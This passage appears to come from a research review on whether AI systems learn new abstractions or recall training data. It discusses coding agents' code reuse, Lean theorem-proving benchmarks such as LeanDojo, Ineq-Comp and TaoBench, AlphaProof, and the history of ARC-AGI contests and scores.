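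Developers can also add abstractions after a proof is finished. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that turns parts of finished Lean proofs into separate theorems. The original prover can therefore succeed without producing well-organised abstractions.

### Reuse by coding agents

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested reuse more directly. They gave coding agents 75 series of five related programming tasks, set in established Python libraries. Each agent's code carried over between tasks, so the agent could build on functions it had already written. The researchers tested four language models, each with two kinds of software for reading and editing code.

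A reference solution for each task showed which existing functions would be useful. The agents used an average of 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written earlier on the second task, but 69.1% by the fifth. They opened the code of at least 98.9% of these functions, so they had not overlooked them. The share of series containing a new version of something that already existed rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the end. The share of tests passed hardly changed.

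Another experiment varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, was told about its earlier work. All of its code remained available in every condition.

| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Short descriptions, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 30.4% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 27.7% |

With the descriptions and encouragement, reuse more than doubled, but the model solved no more tasks. It is unclear how much each contributed to the increase, but the result is direct evidence against the assumption that a machine must reuse its own abstractions to succeed at programming. The series had only five tasks, and the assumption may hold up better over longer projects, where duplicated code has more time to cause problems. Ma and colleagues also found that models that reused more of the libraries' existing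 code generally solved more tasks.

Their measure of reuse also depends on the reference solution. An agent that finds a different but equally good approach may not need the same functions, but it still loses credit for leaving them out. This affects the figures on duplicated code less, because they count only cases where the agent skipped a function but called most of the functions that the skipped one calls.

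A language model could also reuse abstractions without writing them down. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) examined the internal activity of language models as they wrote code. The researchers could separately alter the parts that represented what a function does, which programming language to use, and which strategy to follow. From a single example of a function in one language, the model also formed an internal representation that it could use to write the function in other languages. Such a model might write the same function twice in a project using the same internal abstraction both times.

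That possibility makes the audits harder to interpret, since they covered only text. But the models could have learned these abstractions from human-written code during training, rather than forming them while solving the test problems. To find out, researchers would need to give a model a series of problems built on an unfamiliar idea, then check whether its internal representation of that idea develops along the way and whether disrupting that representation makes the model worse at the later problems.

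## How can a theorem-proving test separate transfer from recall?

A prover that has learned something general can apply it to theorems unlike those in its training data. But if the test theorems closely resemble the training ones, a prover that has memorised proofs may score just as well, so a good test has to control how the test problems differ from the training problems.

### How scoring works

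In a typical test, the prover receives a theorem in Lean with the proof left blank. It fills in the proof, and Lean's checker accepts or rejects it, with no partial credit. Provers usually get several attempts at each theorem, and pass@k is the share of theorems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a theorem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it is

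1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this comes to 27.5% for 32 attempts and 72.4% for 128, so a prover can have a high pass@128 even if nearly all its attempts fail. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, 128 attempts at each of 30 olympiad-style problems. It solved 20.0% of the problems at least once, but only 4.6% of its attempts succeeded.

An "attempt" can also involve much more than one try at writing a proof. ProofBench, a test from the company Vals AI, has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. Epoch AI explains that a model can search Mathlib, run code and take up to 40 turns on each problem. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) reports that four systems had solved all 100 problems by 29 October 2026, the cheapest for about 56 cents per problem. Because the problems are private, these systems are unlikely to have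 memorised the exact answers, but that doesn't show how closely the problems resemble theorems the systems had trained on.

### Theorems made to order

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *INT*, controlled the resemblance by generating both the training theorems and the test theorems. Their program starts from a trivial fact, such as a = a, and applies one axiom at a time. For example:

1. Associativity gives a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c.
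2. Commutativity turns this into a + (b + c) = (b + a) + c.
3. Equal numbers are also "greater than or equal" to each other, so a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c.
4. If d ≥ e, adding d to the left side and e to the right gives a + (b + c) + d ≥ (b + a) + c + e.

The prover must derive the last line from d ≥ e. The researchers know which axioms the proof needs, in what order, and how many steps it takes, so they can keep particular kinds of theorem out of training. They varied the theorem itself, the complexity of the starting expression, the order of the axioms, the combination of axioms, the number of different axioms, and the length of the proof.

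The table shows how well a transformer did on theorems whose proofs use the axioms in familiar or new orders.

| Axiom orders in training | Success on familiar orders | Success on new orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 93.4% | 62.8% |
| 2,000 | 93.6% | 87.9% |
| 5,000 | 93.7% | 91.8% |

These four networks would have looked equally good on a test that used only familiar orders. Each trained on about 1.5 million theorems, so the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than the amount. The pattern was the same for theorems that needed new combinations of axioms. The transformer proved 29.3% of them after training on 25 combinations and 91.3% after training on 300.

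Longer proofs were also difficult. A network that processes formulas as graphs, trained on three-step proofs, solved 92% of three-step problems, 50% of five-step problems and 25% of seven-step problems. When it searched several continuations before choosing each step, it solved 98%, 64% and 40%. The search didn't change the network's weights, so the gains came from better use of what the network had learned in training.

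Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-coded system might do well on INT and still fail on realistic mathematics. INT is best at testing whether a prover can rearrange familiar axioms, of which there are only 18. The prover does not have to learn a new concept.

### Premises that training never used

*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) came closer to real mathematics by using 98,734 theorems from Mathlib. Researchers had usually split such collections into training and test sets at random, but Mathlib often contains groups of nearly identical theorems. For example, two of its lemmas about quaternions, an extension of the ordinary numbers, have the same proof, so a prover trained on one can prove the other from memory.

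Yang's group therefore made a second division, in which every test proof uses at least one premise (an existing definition or theorem) that no training proof uses. The table compares the two divisions. Each method had one attempt per theorem, lasting up to ten minutes, in which it could try many possible steps.

| Method | Random division | New premises |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |
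| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |

ReProver is the group's own prover. Before each step, it retrieves up to 100 premises that look relevant and reads their statements, so in principle it can use a premise that it did not use in training. Retrieval improved its score by 3.6 percentage points on the random division and 3.1 on the new premises, so it did not help more when premises were unfamiliar.

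The LeanDojo comparison mixes novelty with difficulty, so ReProver's fall from 51.2% to 26.3% does not by itself show that about half of its success came from memorising similar proofs. `tidy` fell even more steeply in relative terms, although it is a fixed set of heuristics and memorises nothing. The theorems with new premises must therefore also be harder for some other reason. One likely reason is that this split excludes theorems whose proofs use no premises, and those theorems are often easy. A cleaner test would vary either novelty or difficulty while holding the other fixed.

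### Two copies of a solved problem

*Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts with 75 fairly easy inequalities and alters them in ways that should add little difficulty for a person who could solve the originals. For example, an original might state that x + y ≥ 2√(xy) for non-negative numbers. The first kind of variant copies the inequality with new variables and multiplies the two together, giving (x + y)(z + w) ≥ 4√(xyzw). The second kind replaces the variables, for instance with their squares, which gives x² + y² ≥ 2xy.

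The table shows pass@32 for three specialised provers on the 25 originals that use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and on their variants.

| Prover | Original | Two copies | Changed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 58.6% | 52.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4% | 11.7% | 45.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 0.4% | 14.0% |

With 3,200 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 60% of the originals but only one of the 25 doubled problems. A prover that works out each half separately should do worse on doubled problems, because if it succeeds on the original in 10% of attempts, it will get both halves right in about 1%. A person would avoid this by proving the original once, as a lemma, and using it twice. Doubled problems are therefore a simple test of whether a prover creates and reuses an abstraction, which most of these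 provers did not do.

The mathematics was probably not the obstacle, since OpenAI's o3 could usually solve such combinations in ordinary language. The specialised provers' comments often included the right inequality, but their Lean code did not use it and instead tried to reduce everything to sums of squares with an automated tool.

Zhao and colleagues also ran what was in effect a one-shot test, putting the complete proof of the original problem in the prompt and asking for a proof of the variant. They concluded that models continued to struggle, but their figures also show a large benefit. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about 26% across all 150 variants without the original's proof and 50% with it (pass@128). The worked example was often useful, but the model could not reliably apply the same proof twice. On the doubled problems in the table's category,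 it scored 19% without the proof and 16% with it.

Training on variants helped even more narrowly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-SFT on about 8,000 proofs of problems built from those 25 originals. The model then solved 56% of the doubled versions of those 25, up from 4%, but hardly improved on variants of the other 50 originals. The gain looks more like familiarity with particular inequalities than a general grasp of how to combine two results.

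### The same exercises with unfamiliar definitions

*TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mathematical content the same and changes the definitions. Its 150 exercises come from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. The Lean version builds many basic concepts from scratch, including the natural numbers, sets and limits, although Mathlib already has them. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a.

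An AI agent gathered the definitions that each exercise needs into a single file. GPT-5.1 then restated the exercise in Mathlib's terms and checked whether the two versions meant the same thing. Human experts found and corrected 33 problems in the translations. Each exercise therefore has two versions that differ mainly in vocabulary.

The table gives the results for both forms. The specialised provers had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the general-purpose models in the last three rows had eight.

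| Model | Definitions from scratch | Mathlib's definitions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without written reasoning | 38.0% | 54.7% | 16.7 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
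| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

The paper reports that the specialised provers' scores dropped by "roughly 26%" on average. This figure is in percentage points; in relative terms, they solved about 41% fewer exercises. The general-purpose models lost about 17 points on average, and GPT-5.1 scored highest on the from-scratch version despite having far fewer attempts than the provers.

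The drop was much larger on exercises that needed many new definitions. On the 35 exercises that needed none, the average scores on the two forms were 67.1% and 68.1%. On the 34 that needed at least ten, the average scores were 6.4% with the new definitions and 53.4% with Mathlib's.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the main problem is poor generalisation to unfamiliar definitions rather than the difficulty of the exercises. This is plausible, but equivalent statements can take very different amounts of work to prove. One exercise states that if a property passes from each number m + 1 down to m, and holds for n, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved this in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's numbers and in none with Tao's. With Tao's definitions, it first had to prove facts about addition and order that Mathlib already provides. The prompts contained the material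 needed to state each exercise, but not necessarily all the earlier results that a student working through the book would have. An exercise with ten new definitions may therefore require a long proof as well as unfamiliar vocabulary.

The general-purpose models had to do the same extra work, but their scores fell less, which suggests that specialised training on Mathlib explains part of the gap. The difference is clearest in set theory, where Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 52 of the 64 exercises with Mathlib's definitions and 25 with Tao's, while GPT-5.1 solved 51 and 41. The two groups of models had different numbers of attempts, so it is hard to say how large a part specialisation plays.

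The specialised provers made some use of the new definitions. When the researchers removed these definitions from the prompt, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's score fell from 49.3% to 30.0%, and the score of the weakest prover, Kimina-Prover-8B, fell from 22.0% to 20.0%. The larger prover could evidently use new definitions from the prompt to solve some problems, which is a modest form of in-context learning.

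There seem to be no published TaoBench scores for the models of late 2026. The closest newer evidence is *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026), which tested provers on combinatorics on words, a field that Mathlib does not cover. The field studies patterns in sequences of symbols, such as repetition. Srinivasan and Patawar wrote a small Lean library with 22 definitions and 71 lemmas, then set 90 theorems. Existing specialised provers proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of them, and a general-purpose model without special tools proved 58.9%. Their own system, in which a general-purpose model could consult the library and work from a separate plan, proved 96.7%.

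This system had the basic lemmas as well as the definitions, so its success fits the idea that missing lemmas caused some of the difficulty in TaoBench. It also shows that a system can adapt to a new formal vocabulary without changes to its weights. But mathematicians have studied the field for a long time, and Srinivasan and Patawar note that others had already formalised much of it in Isabelle. The model may have already known the ideas and only needed to learn new names for them.

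A system given the necessary background may still fail to prove a theorem. *CAM-Bench* (2026) turns textbook exercises in optimisation and numerical analysis into self-contained Lean theorems. When it appeared in May, systems that searched for proofs step by step did better than models given 32 separate attempts, but still failed to prove many of the theorems.

### Provers that learn as they work

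The provers in these tests kept their weights fixed while they worked on a theorem. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, changed its weights to suit each hard problem. It had already trained for weeks on millions of formal problems, most of them automatic translations from ordinary language. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes what it did next when it faced a difficult new problem:

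1. It generated a large set of variants of the problem.
2. It searched for proofs of the variants and of the problem itself, using Lean to check them.
3. It updated its weights using the proofs it found.
4. It repeated the search with the updated weights until it solved the original problem.

A variant might restrict the claim to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit, according to Rute (2024), summarising an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains that the updates applied only to the problem at hand. The method therefore closely resembles the test-time training that Akyürek and colleagues used on grid puzzles, with variants of a theorem in place of miniature puzzles. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that an extension of Kimina-Prover also uses this method.

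Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. With a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one below the gold-medal threshold. The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have memorised their solutions. It also adapted, since its weights changed as it worked.

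The result is less informative about how efficiently AlphaProof learned. It was given no worked examples of the new problem, but it generated a great many variants to practice on. The two systems took up to three days on some problems, while students had two sessions of 4.5 hours for all six. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. One of AlphaProof's developers has suggested that practicing on variants was crucial, but we can't tell from the contest score alone how much this practice added to the weeks of earlier training. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

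In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) removed all human proofs from the training. Their system, Minimo, starts with a small, randomly initialized transformer and the axioms of either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It invents statements, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. Grammatical rules limit its choices as it writes, so even an untrained network produces meaningful statements, though many are false.

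At first, Minimo proves only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, which would leave it with little to learn from. However, a failed search often proves something else. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for example, Minimo may find a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. It trains on such results as though they had been the original goals. It also estimates how hard each proved statement was, using the probability its network had assigned to the steps of the proof, and tries to generate conjectures that are hard but provable. When the researchers stopped it from learning from failed searches, its conjectures became too easy.

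Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo in five rounds of 200 conjectures each and tested it on 35 human-written theorems from a classic logic textbook and ten from an online game that teaches Lean. Its success rate rose steadily over the rounds. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers, which requires induction on the right variable.

Minimo was not trained on human proofs, so it can't be recalling one. It may have generated some of the test theorems by chance during training, but then it would have found the proofs itself. Its results are therefore unusually good evidence of learning to learn within a single area, although on a very small scale. The test had to avoid theorems that depend on earlier lemmas, because Minimo starts every proof from the axioms and cannot add anything to its library.

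Minimo gets better at searching but never gains a new concept, which Poesia and colleagues consider a crucial limitation. It therefore makes conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. In group theory, one of its hardest conjectures concluded that e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element, meaning that multiplying any element by e leaves that element unchanged. The proof took nine steps, but few people would have a reason to use the result again.

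### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems also solved open problems in mathematics. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a general language model with a specialised prover, solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Kung and colleagues then solved the same nine with LEAP, which uses only a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave LEAP formal statements and definitions but no reference proofs.

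LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly. If this fails, it writes a plan that divides the theorem into lemmas, and Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem. A language model also reviews the plan, because a plan can be logically valid without making the problem any easier. LEAP then works on each lemma in the same way. It keeps all its plans and lemmas in one graph, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to the others. It can also propose lemmas before it needs them.

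Kung and colleagues found that sharing lemmas this way worked better than keeping the search branches separate. With the complete system, Gemini solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates. On their own, Gemini and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B each solved none in 128 attempts per problem. These results are better evidence for the value of reuse than the audits of LEGO-Prover, at least for lemmas within a single proof.

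Solving an open problem is much stronger evidence against simple recall than solving a public benchmark problem, because the system can't have memorised the answer unless someone had published a solution that nobody noticed. The evidence is clearest for the first solver. AlphaProof Nexus had already proved the nine Erdős problems by the time LEAP solved them, though LEAP did not receive those proofs.

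Open problems are less useful for testing whether a system can learn from a few examples. A system may solve one by combining methods from thousands of papers in its training data. Mathematicians work in much the same way, so the proof is no less impressive, but the system could have done most of its learning before it saw the problem. The proof also doesn't show how many examples of a method the system needed before it could use it. A few-shot test would have to introduce a method that is new to the system, provide a known number of examples, and measure how much they improve its results on further problems. An open problem usually comes with no such examples and no way to compare results with and without them.

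Solving one open problem also does not show whether the system could use what it learned on the next. Two other tests of provers do not show this either. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard accepts any correct solution and does not try to reward reusable code. *AutoformBench* (November 2026) requires provers to construct missing theory as well as proofs, but it keeps each problem in a separate workspace. As a next step, *AutoformBench* suggests giving agents related theorems to see whether they recognise the theory the theorems share, build it once, and use it for all of them.

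## What happened to the puzzles designed to measure how efficiently a system learns?

A clean test of few-shot learning would fix the number of examples and keep the tasks new. Chollet's grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are designed to do both. The first version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019 with a formal definition of intelligence, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The winner of the first public contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and the winner of the latest, in December 2026, solved 91.25% of a harder set. Machines have clearly become much better at the puzzles, but it is less clear that they have become more efficient learners in Chollet's sense.

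### Intelligence as efficiency

Because developers can buy skill with training data or built-in knowledge, Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* to measure how efficiently a system acquires it. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up better at it. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

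to a system's intelligence. The full formula is

I = average over tasks of ( ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) )

Let H(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and let H(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task.

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on reaching it.
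- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of examples and feedback, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.
- GD, generalisation difficulty, is H(S | S′, system) / H(S), where S′ is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It is the share of the solution that neither the examples nor the system's starting state explains.
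- P, priors, is (H(S) − H(S | system)) / H(S), the share of the solution that the system has before it starts.
- E, experience, adds up how much each new piece of data shortens the remaining distance to the solution, again divided by H(S).

Suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 100 bits long. One system starts with general ideas about shapes and counting that reduce this to 60 bits, so P = 0.4. If E = 0.3 and GD = 0.35, the ratio is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Another system has practised on thousands of similar puzzles and starts only 10 bits from the solution, so P = 0.9. If E and GD are both 0.05, its ratio is about 0.05. Both systems solve the puzzle, but the first system's ratio is almost ten times as high. Prior knowledge lowers the ratio both by raising P and by limiting how high GD can be.

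Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one would have classified it correctly. Chollet therefore did not expect the simplest program that fits a puzzle's examples to generalise well, which goes against the usual preference for short programs.

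Nobody can calculate GD, P or E in practice, because all three depend on H, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Finding a short program gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. ω is a matter of judgement, which leaves skill as the only part of the formula that a test measures directly. Chollet hoped for "a computable approximation", but acknowledged that ARC came without a measure of how much generalisation each puzzle requires. ARC's score is the fraction of puzzles solved, and whether it reflects efficiency depends on how well the test controls priors and experience.

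The definition is also hard to apply to language models. Chollet wanted to control for knowledge about the world but not for strategies of learning, because he considered those strategies to be intelligence itself. Training on a large part of the web gives a model both, and there is no good way to separate them. The model's skill can therefore be credited either to what its developers put into training or to the model having learned how to learn. *On the Measure of Intelligence* notes that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategies is partly subjective even for people. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts more generally that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet himself did not present the definition as the only correct one.

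### Why the puzzles count as program synthesis

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has an average of 3.3 example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. In one puzzle, the solver has to extend a diagonal line until it meets a red obstacle, then make it bounce off. In another, the solver counts the shapes in the grid and outputs the most common one. Given a new input grid, the solver must construct the whole output grid, including its size, and get every cell right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the current contests allow two.

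The puzzles avoid language and pictures of real objects. They are meant to require only "Core Knowledge", the ideas that some developmental psychologists think people are born with: that objects hold together and persist, that agents have goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have simple geometric relations. If every solver starts with this knowledge and gets the same examples, differences in scores should mostly reflect differences in learning. One weakness Chollet listed is that nobody knows exactly which knowledge is innate.

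A set of input-output pairs is the usual specification in program synthesis, so Chollet wrote that for anyone trying to solve it, ARC is "perhaps best understood as a program synthesis benchmark". The 2019 paper sketches a solver:

1. Write a small programming language whose basic operations express Core Knowledge.
2. For each puzzle, search for programs that turn every example input into its output, reusing pieces that helped with earlier puzzles.
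3. Rank the programs by simplicity or likelihood, and run the best three on the test grid.

A single programming language can express solutions to most of the public puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a language in which people had already written solutions to half of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown five solved puzzles at a time, wrote correct programs in the same language for 361 of the 392 puzzles it attempted from the other half. The study also used programs to model 6,261 distinct wrong answers that people gave. This is good evidence that programs can describe the task, though not that people or machines solve it by writing programs.

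### How well do people do?

Human scores depend a lot on who is tested and whether they work alone. Chollet first checked that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each puzzle. Two people later scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and between them they solved every puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that these two people were probably not typical.

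The largest study, H-ARC by LeGris and colleagues (2024), recruited 1,729 people online. They averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle, and for 99% of the puzzles at least one of them succeeded. So a group of ten people can solve nearly all of ARC, but a typical online participant failed about a third of the evaluation puzzles.

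For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, so a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could qualify. This explains how IntuitionLabs could write that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 while The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described a score of 75% as well beyond human level. The 100% figure combines everyone's best efforts, but the 75% claim makes sense only if "human level" means something closer to the score of one ordinary person.

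### Brute force, practice and long reasoning

Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, hosted the first ARC competition in 2020. The winning program had many hand-written operations, such as cropping, recolouring and reflecting a grid. It tried short combinations of them, kept those that reproduced the examples, and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has run the contests since 2024, later calculated that the 2020 entries had together solved 49%, all by some form of brute-force search.

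Chollet had planned public contests partly to expose shortcuts, and this one exposed one. Many puzzles evidently had solutions short enough for a program to find by trying every combination of operations, once a programmer had supplied the right ones. The program learned nothing from one puzzle that helped it with the next. In the formula, P was high because people had done most of the learning beforehand.

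Progress was slow until 2024, when test-time training became the leading method. ARC Prize announced a record above 40% in July, and a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% on the private puzzles by the end of the contest. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe how the ARChitects' system worked:

1. The team fine-tuned a language model to write output grids as text.
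2. For each test puzzle, the system trained the model again on that puzzle's examples.
3. It generated candidate answers by following every continuation whose probability stayed above a cut-off.
4. It rotated, reflected or otherwise transformed the puzzle, and preferred the answers that the model still found likely in the transformed versions.

The method is close to the one Akyürek and colleagues tested, and their controlled comparison is the best reason to think that the 2024 systems learned from the examples. But those systems also had far more practice than Chollet intended. ARC's handmade puzzles were supposed to be hard to produce artificially, so that nobody could raise a score with unlimited data. By 2024, researchers had written generators that produced endless new instances of the public training puzzles, and a language model had written generators for new puzzles.

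In December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough" score by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Still, o3 was a general-purpose model, and it did much better than systems built for the contest.

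Extra computing can raise the score, which makes it harder to read as a measure of learning efficiency. The foundation later tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on ARC-AGI-2 at two settings. It scored 22.8% when set to think briefly and 42.4% when set to think for a very long time. Its weights and the examples were the same both times, so it had the same priors and experience. Under Chollet's formula, the model would count as much more intelligent at the second setting, because the formula doesn't account for computing. The 2019 paper does mention efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions.

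### The second version, from 24% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines more rules in each puzzle. It has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026). One set is public, the semi-private set is for testing commercial models over the internet, and the private set is for contests. Contest entries run offline on four mid-range graphics processors (Nvidia L4s) and have 12 hours in total to solve the semi-private and private sets.

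Success on the first version did not carry over very well to the 2025 contest. ARC Prize reported that the ARChitects came second with 16.5%, even though they had a newer system. The winner, NVARC, followed the ARChitects' earlier design and scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. It used a language model with at most four billion weights, trained on 3.26 million samples from synthetic puzzles and existing collections. Chollet had wanted the test to prevent roughly this kind of large-scale training from raising scores.

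But more practice puzzles do not always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, and took unusual care to make the examples determine the rule. They kept a rule only if it behaved differently from every other rule on a fixed set of test inputs. Of 89,600 candidate programs, all written differently, 29,423 did the same thing as another candidate, apart from a rotation or reflection. They also required each puzzle's examples to rule out the closest competing rules and 12 simple shortcuts, such as always copying the input.

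Training NVARC's released model further on 1,920 real puzzle records raised its average score on the semi-private set from 29.0% to 31.7%. No version trained with the synthetic puzzles did better than the one trained on real puzzles alone. One likely reason is that the synthetic puzzles looked different from the real ones. The output grid had the same dimensions as the input in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had also already seen millions of synthetic samples. These results suggest that training on more puzzles improves a model's skill mainly when those puzzles resemble the ones in the test.

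ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback (for instance, from running a program on the examples) and revises it. The solution can be a program or a set of network weights. SOAR, which won second prize for papers, has a language model write and revise programs, then trains the model on its own attempts. It scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. The start-up Poetiq built a loop around commercial models without retraining them. ARC Prize verified its score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2 in early December 2025, and later that month the company reported 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per puzzle.

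A refinement loop gets more out of each example because the system can find out which of its ideas are wrong. This is closer to learning than making a single guess. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concluded that leading reasoning models' performance was still tied to how much relevant knowledge they had acquired in training.

Coding agents took the loop further in 2026. An agent can write a program, run it, look at the intermediate grids and fix the mistakes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that produces some candidates this way and others in one go, then has a judge compare them using records of how each was produced. The offline contest entries adopted similar methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran several agents on each puzzle in separate workspaces,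 then inspected their programs and revised the answers in another step. The system used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

Chollet's hypothetical solver from 2019 also wrote programs and checked them against the examples, so the prediction that ARC would be a program-synthesis problem has held up fairly well. But Chollet thought that somebody would have to design a special programming language containing the Core Knowledge operations, and considered this critical to progress. The agents instead relied on a language model, which had learned from a vast amount of human code and text what sort of program a person might have in mind.

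The target for 2026 was 85% on the private set, although the top score would win the grand prize even if it fell short, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Four teams reached the target, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The systems ran offline on hidden puzzles, so they could not have looked up the answers. The hardware limit was the same as for NVARC's 24.03%, so the cost per puzzle was probably similar.

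The result shows that a machine can reliably and cheaply infer new rules of this kind from a few examples, but not that it needed little preparation. The individual puzzles were new, but the type had been public for seven years, along with thousands of examples, several generators and a large literature on how to solve them. Across the two contests of 2026, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, and Nguyen and Trinh alone reported 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles, so developers had many chances to learn what worked on this type of puzzle.

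*PotARCin* (2026) suggests how much familiarity with the puzzles might matter. It tests five aspects of the same skill for each puzzle, and a system passes only if it gets all of them right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to low effort, passed on 58.2% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles and 4.0% of a new set. The new puzzles may be harder, so memory of the old ones may not explain the whole difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also far from the strongest system by the end of 2026.

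### Small networks and no network at all

Some solvers have come much closer to learning from scratch. The 2025 paper prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million weights that repeatedly revises its answer. It learns only from ARC-style puzzles, with no language training. It scored 7.8% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. A simplified version in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) scored 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

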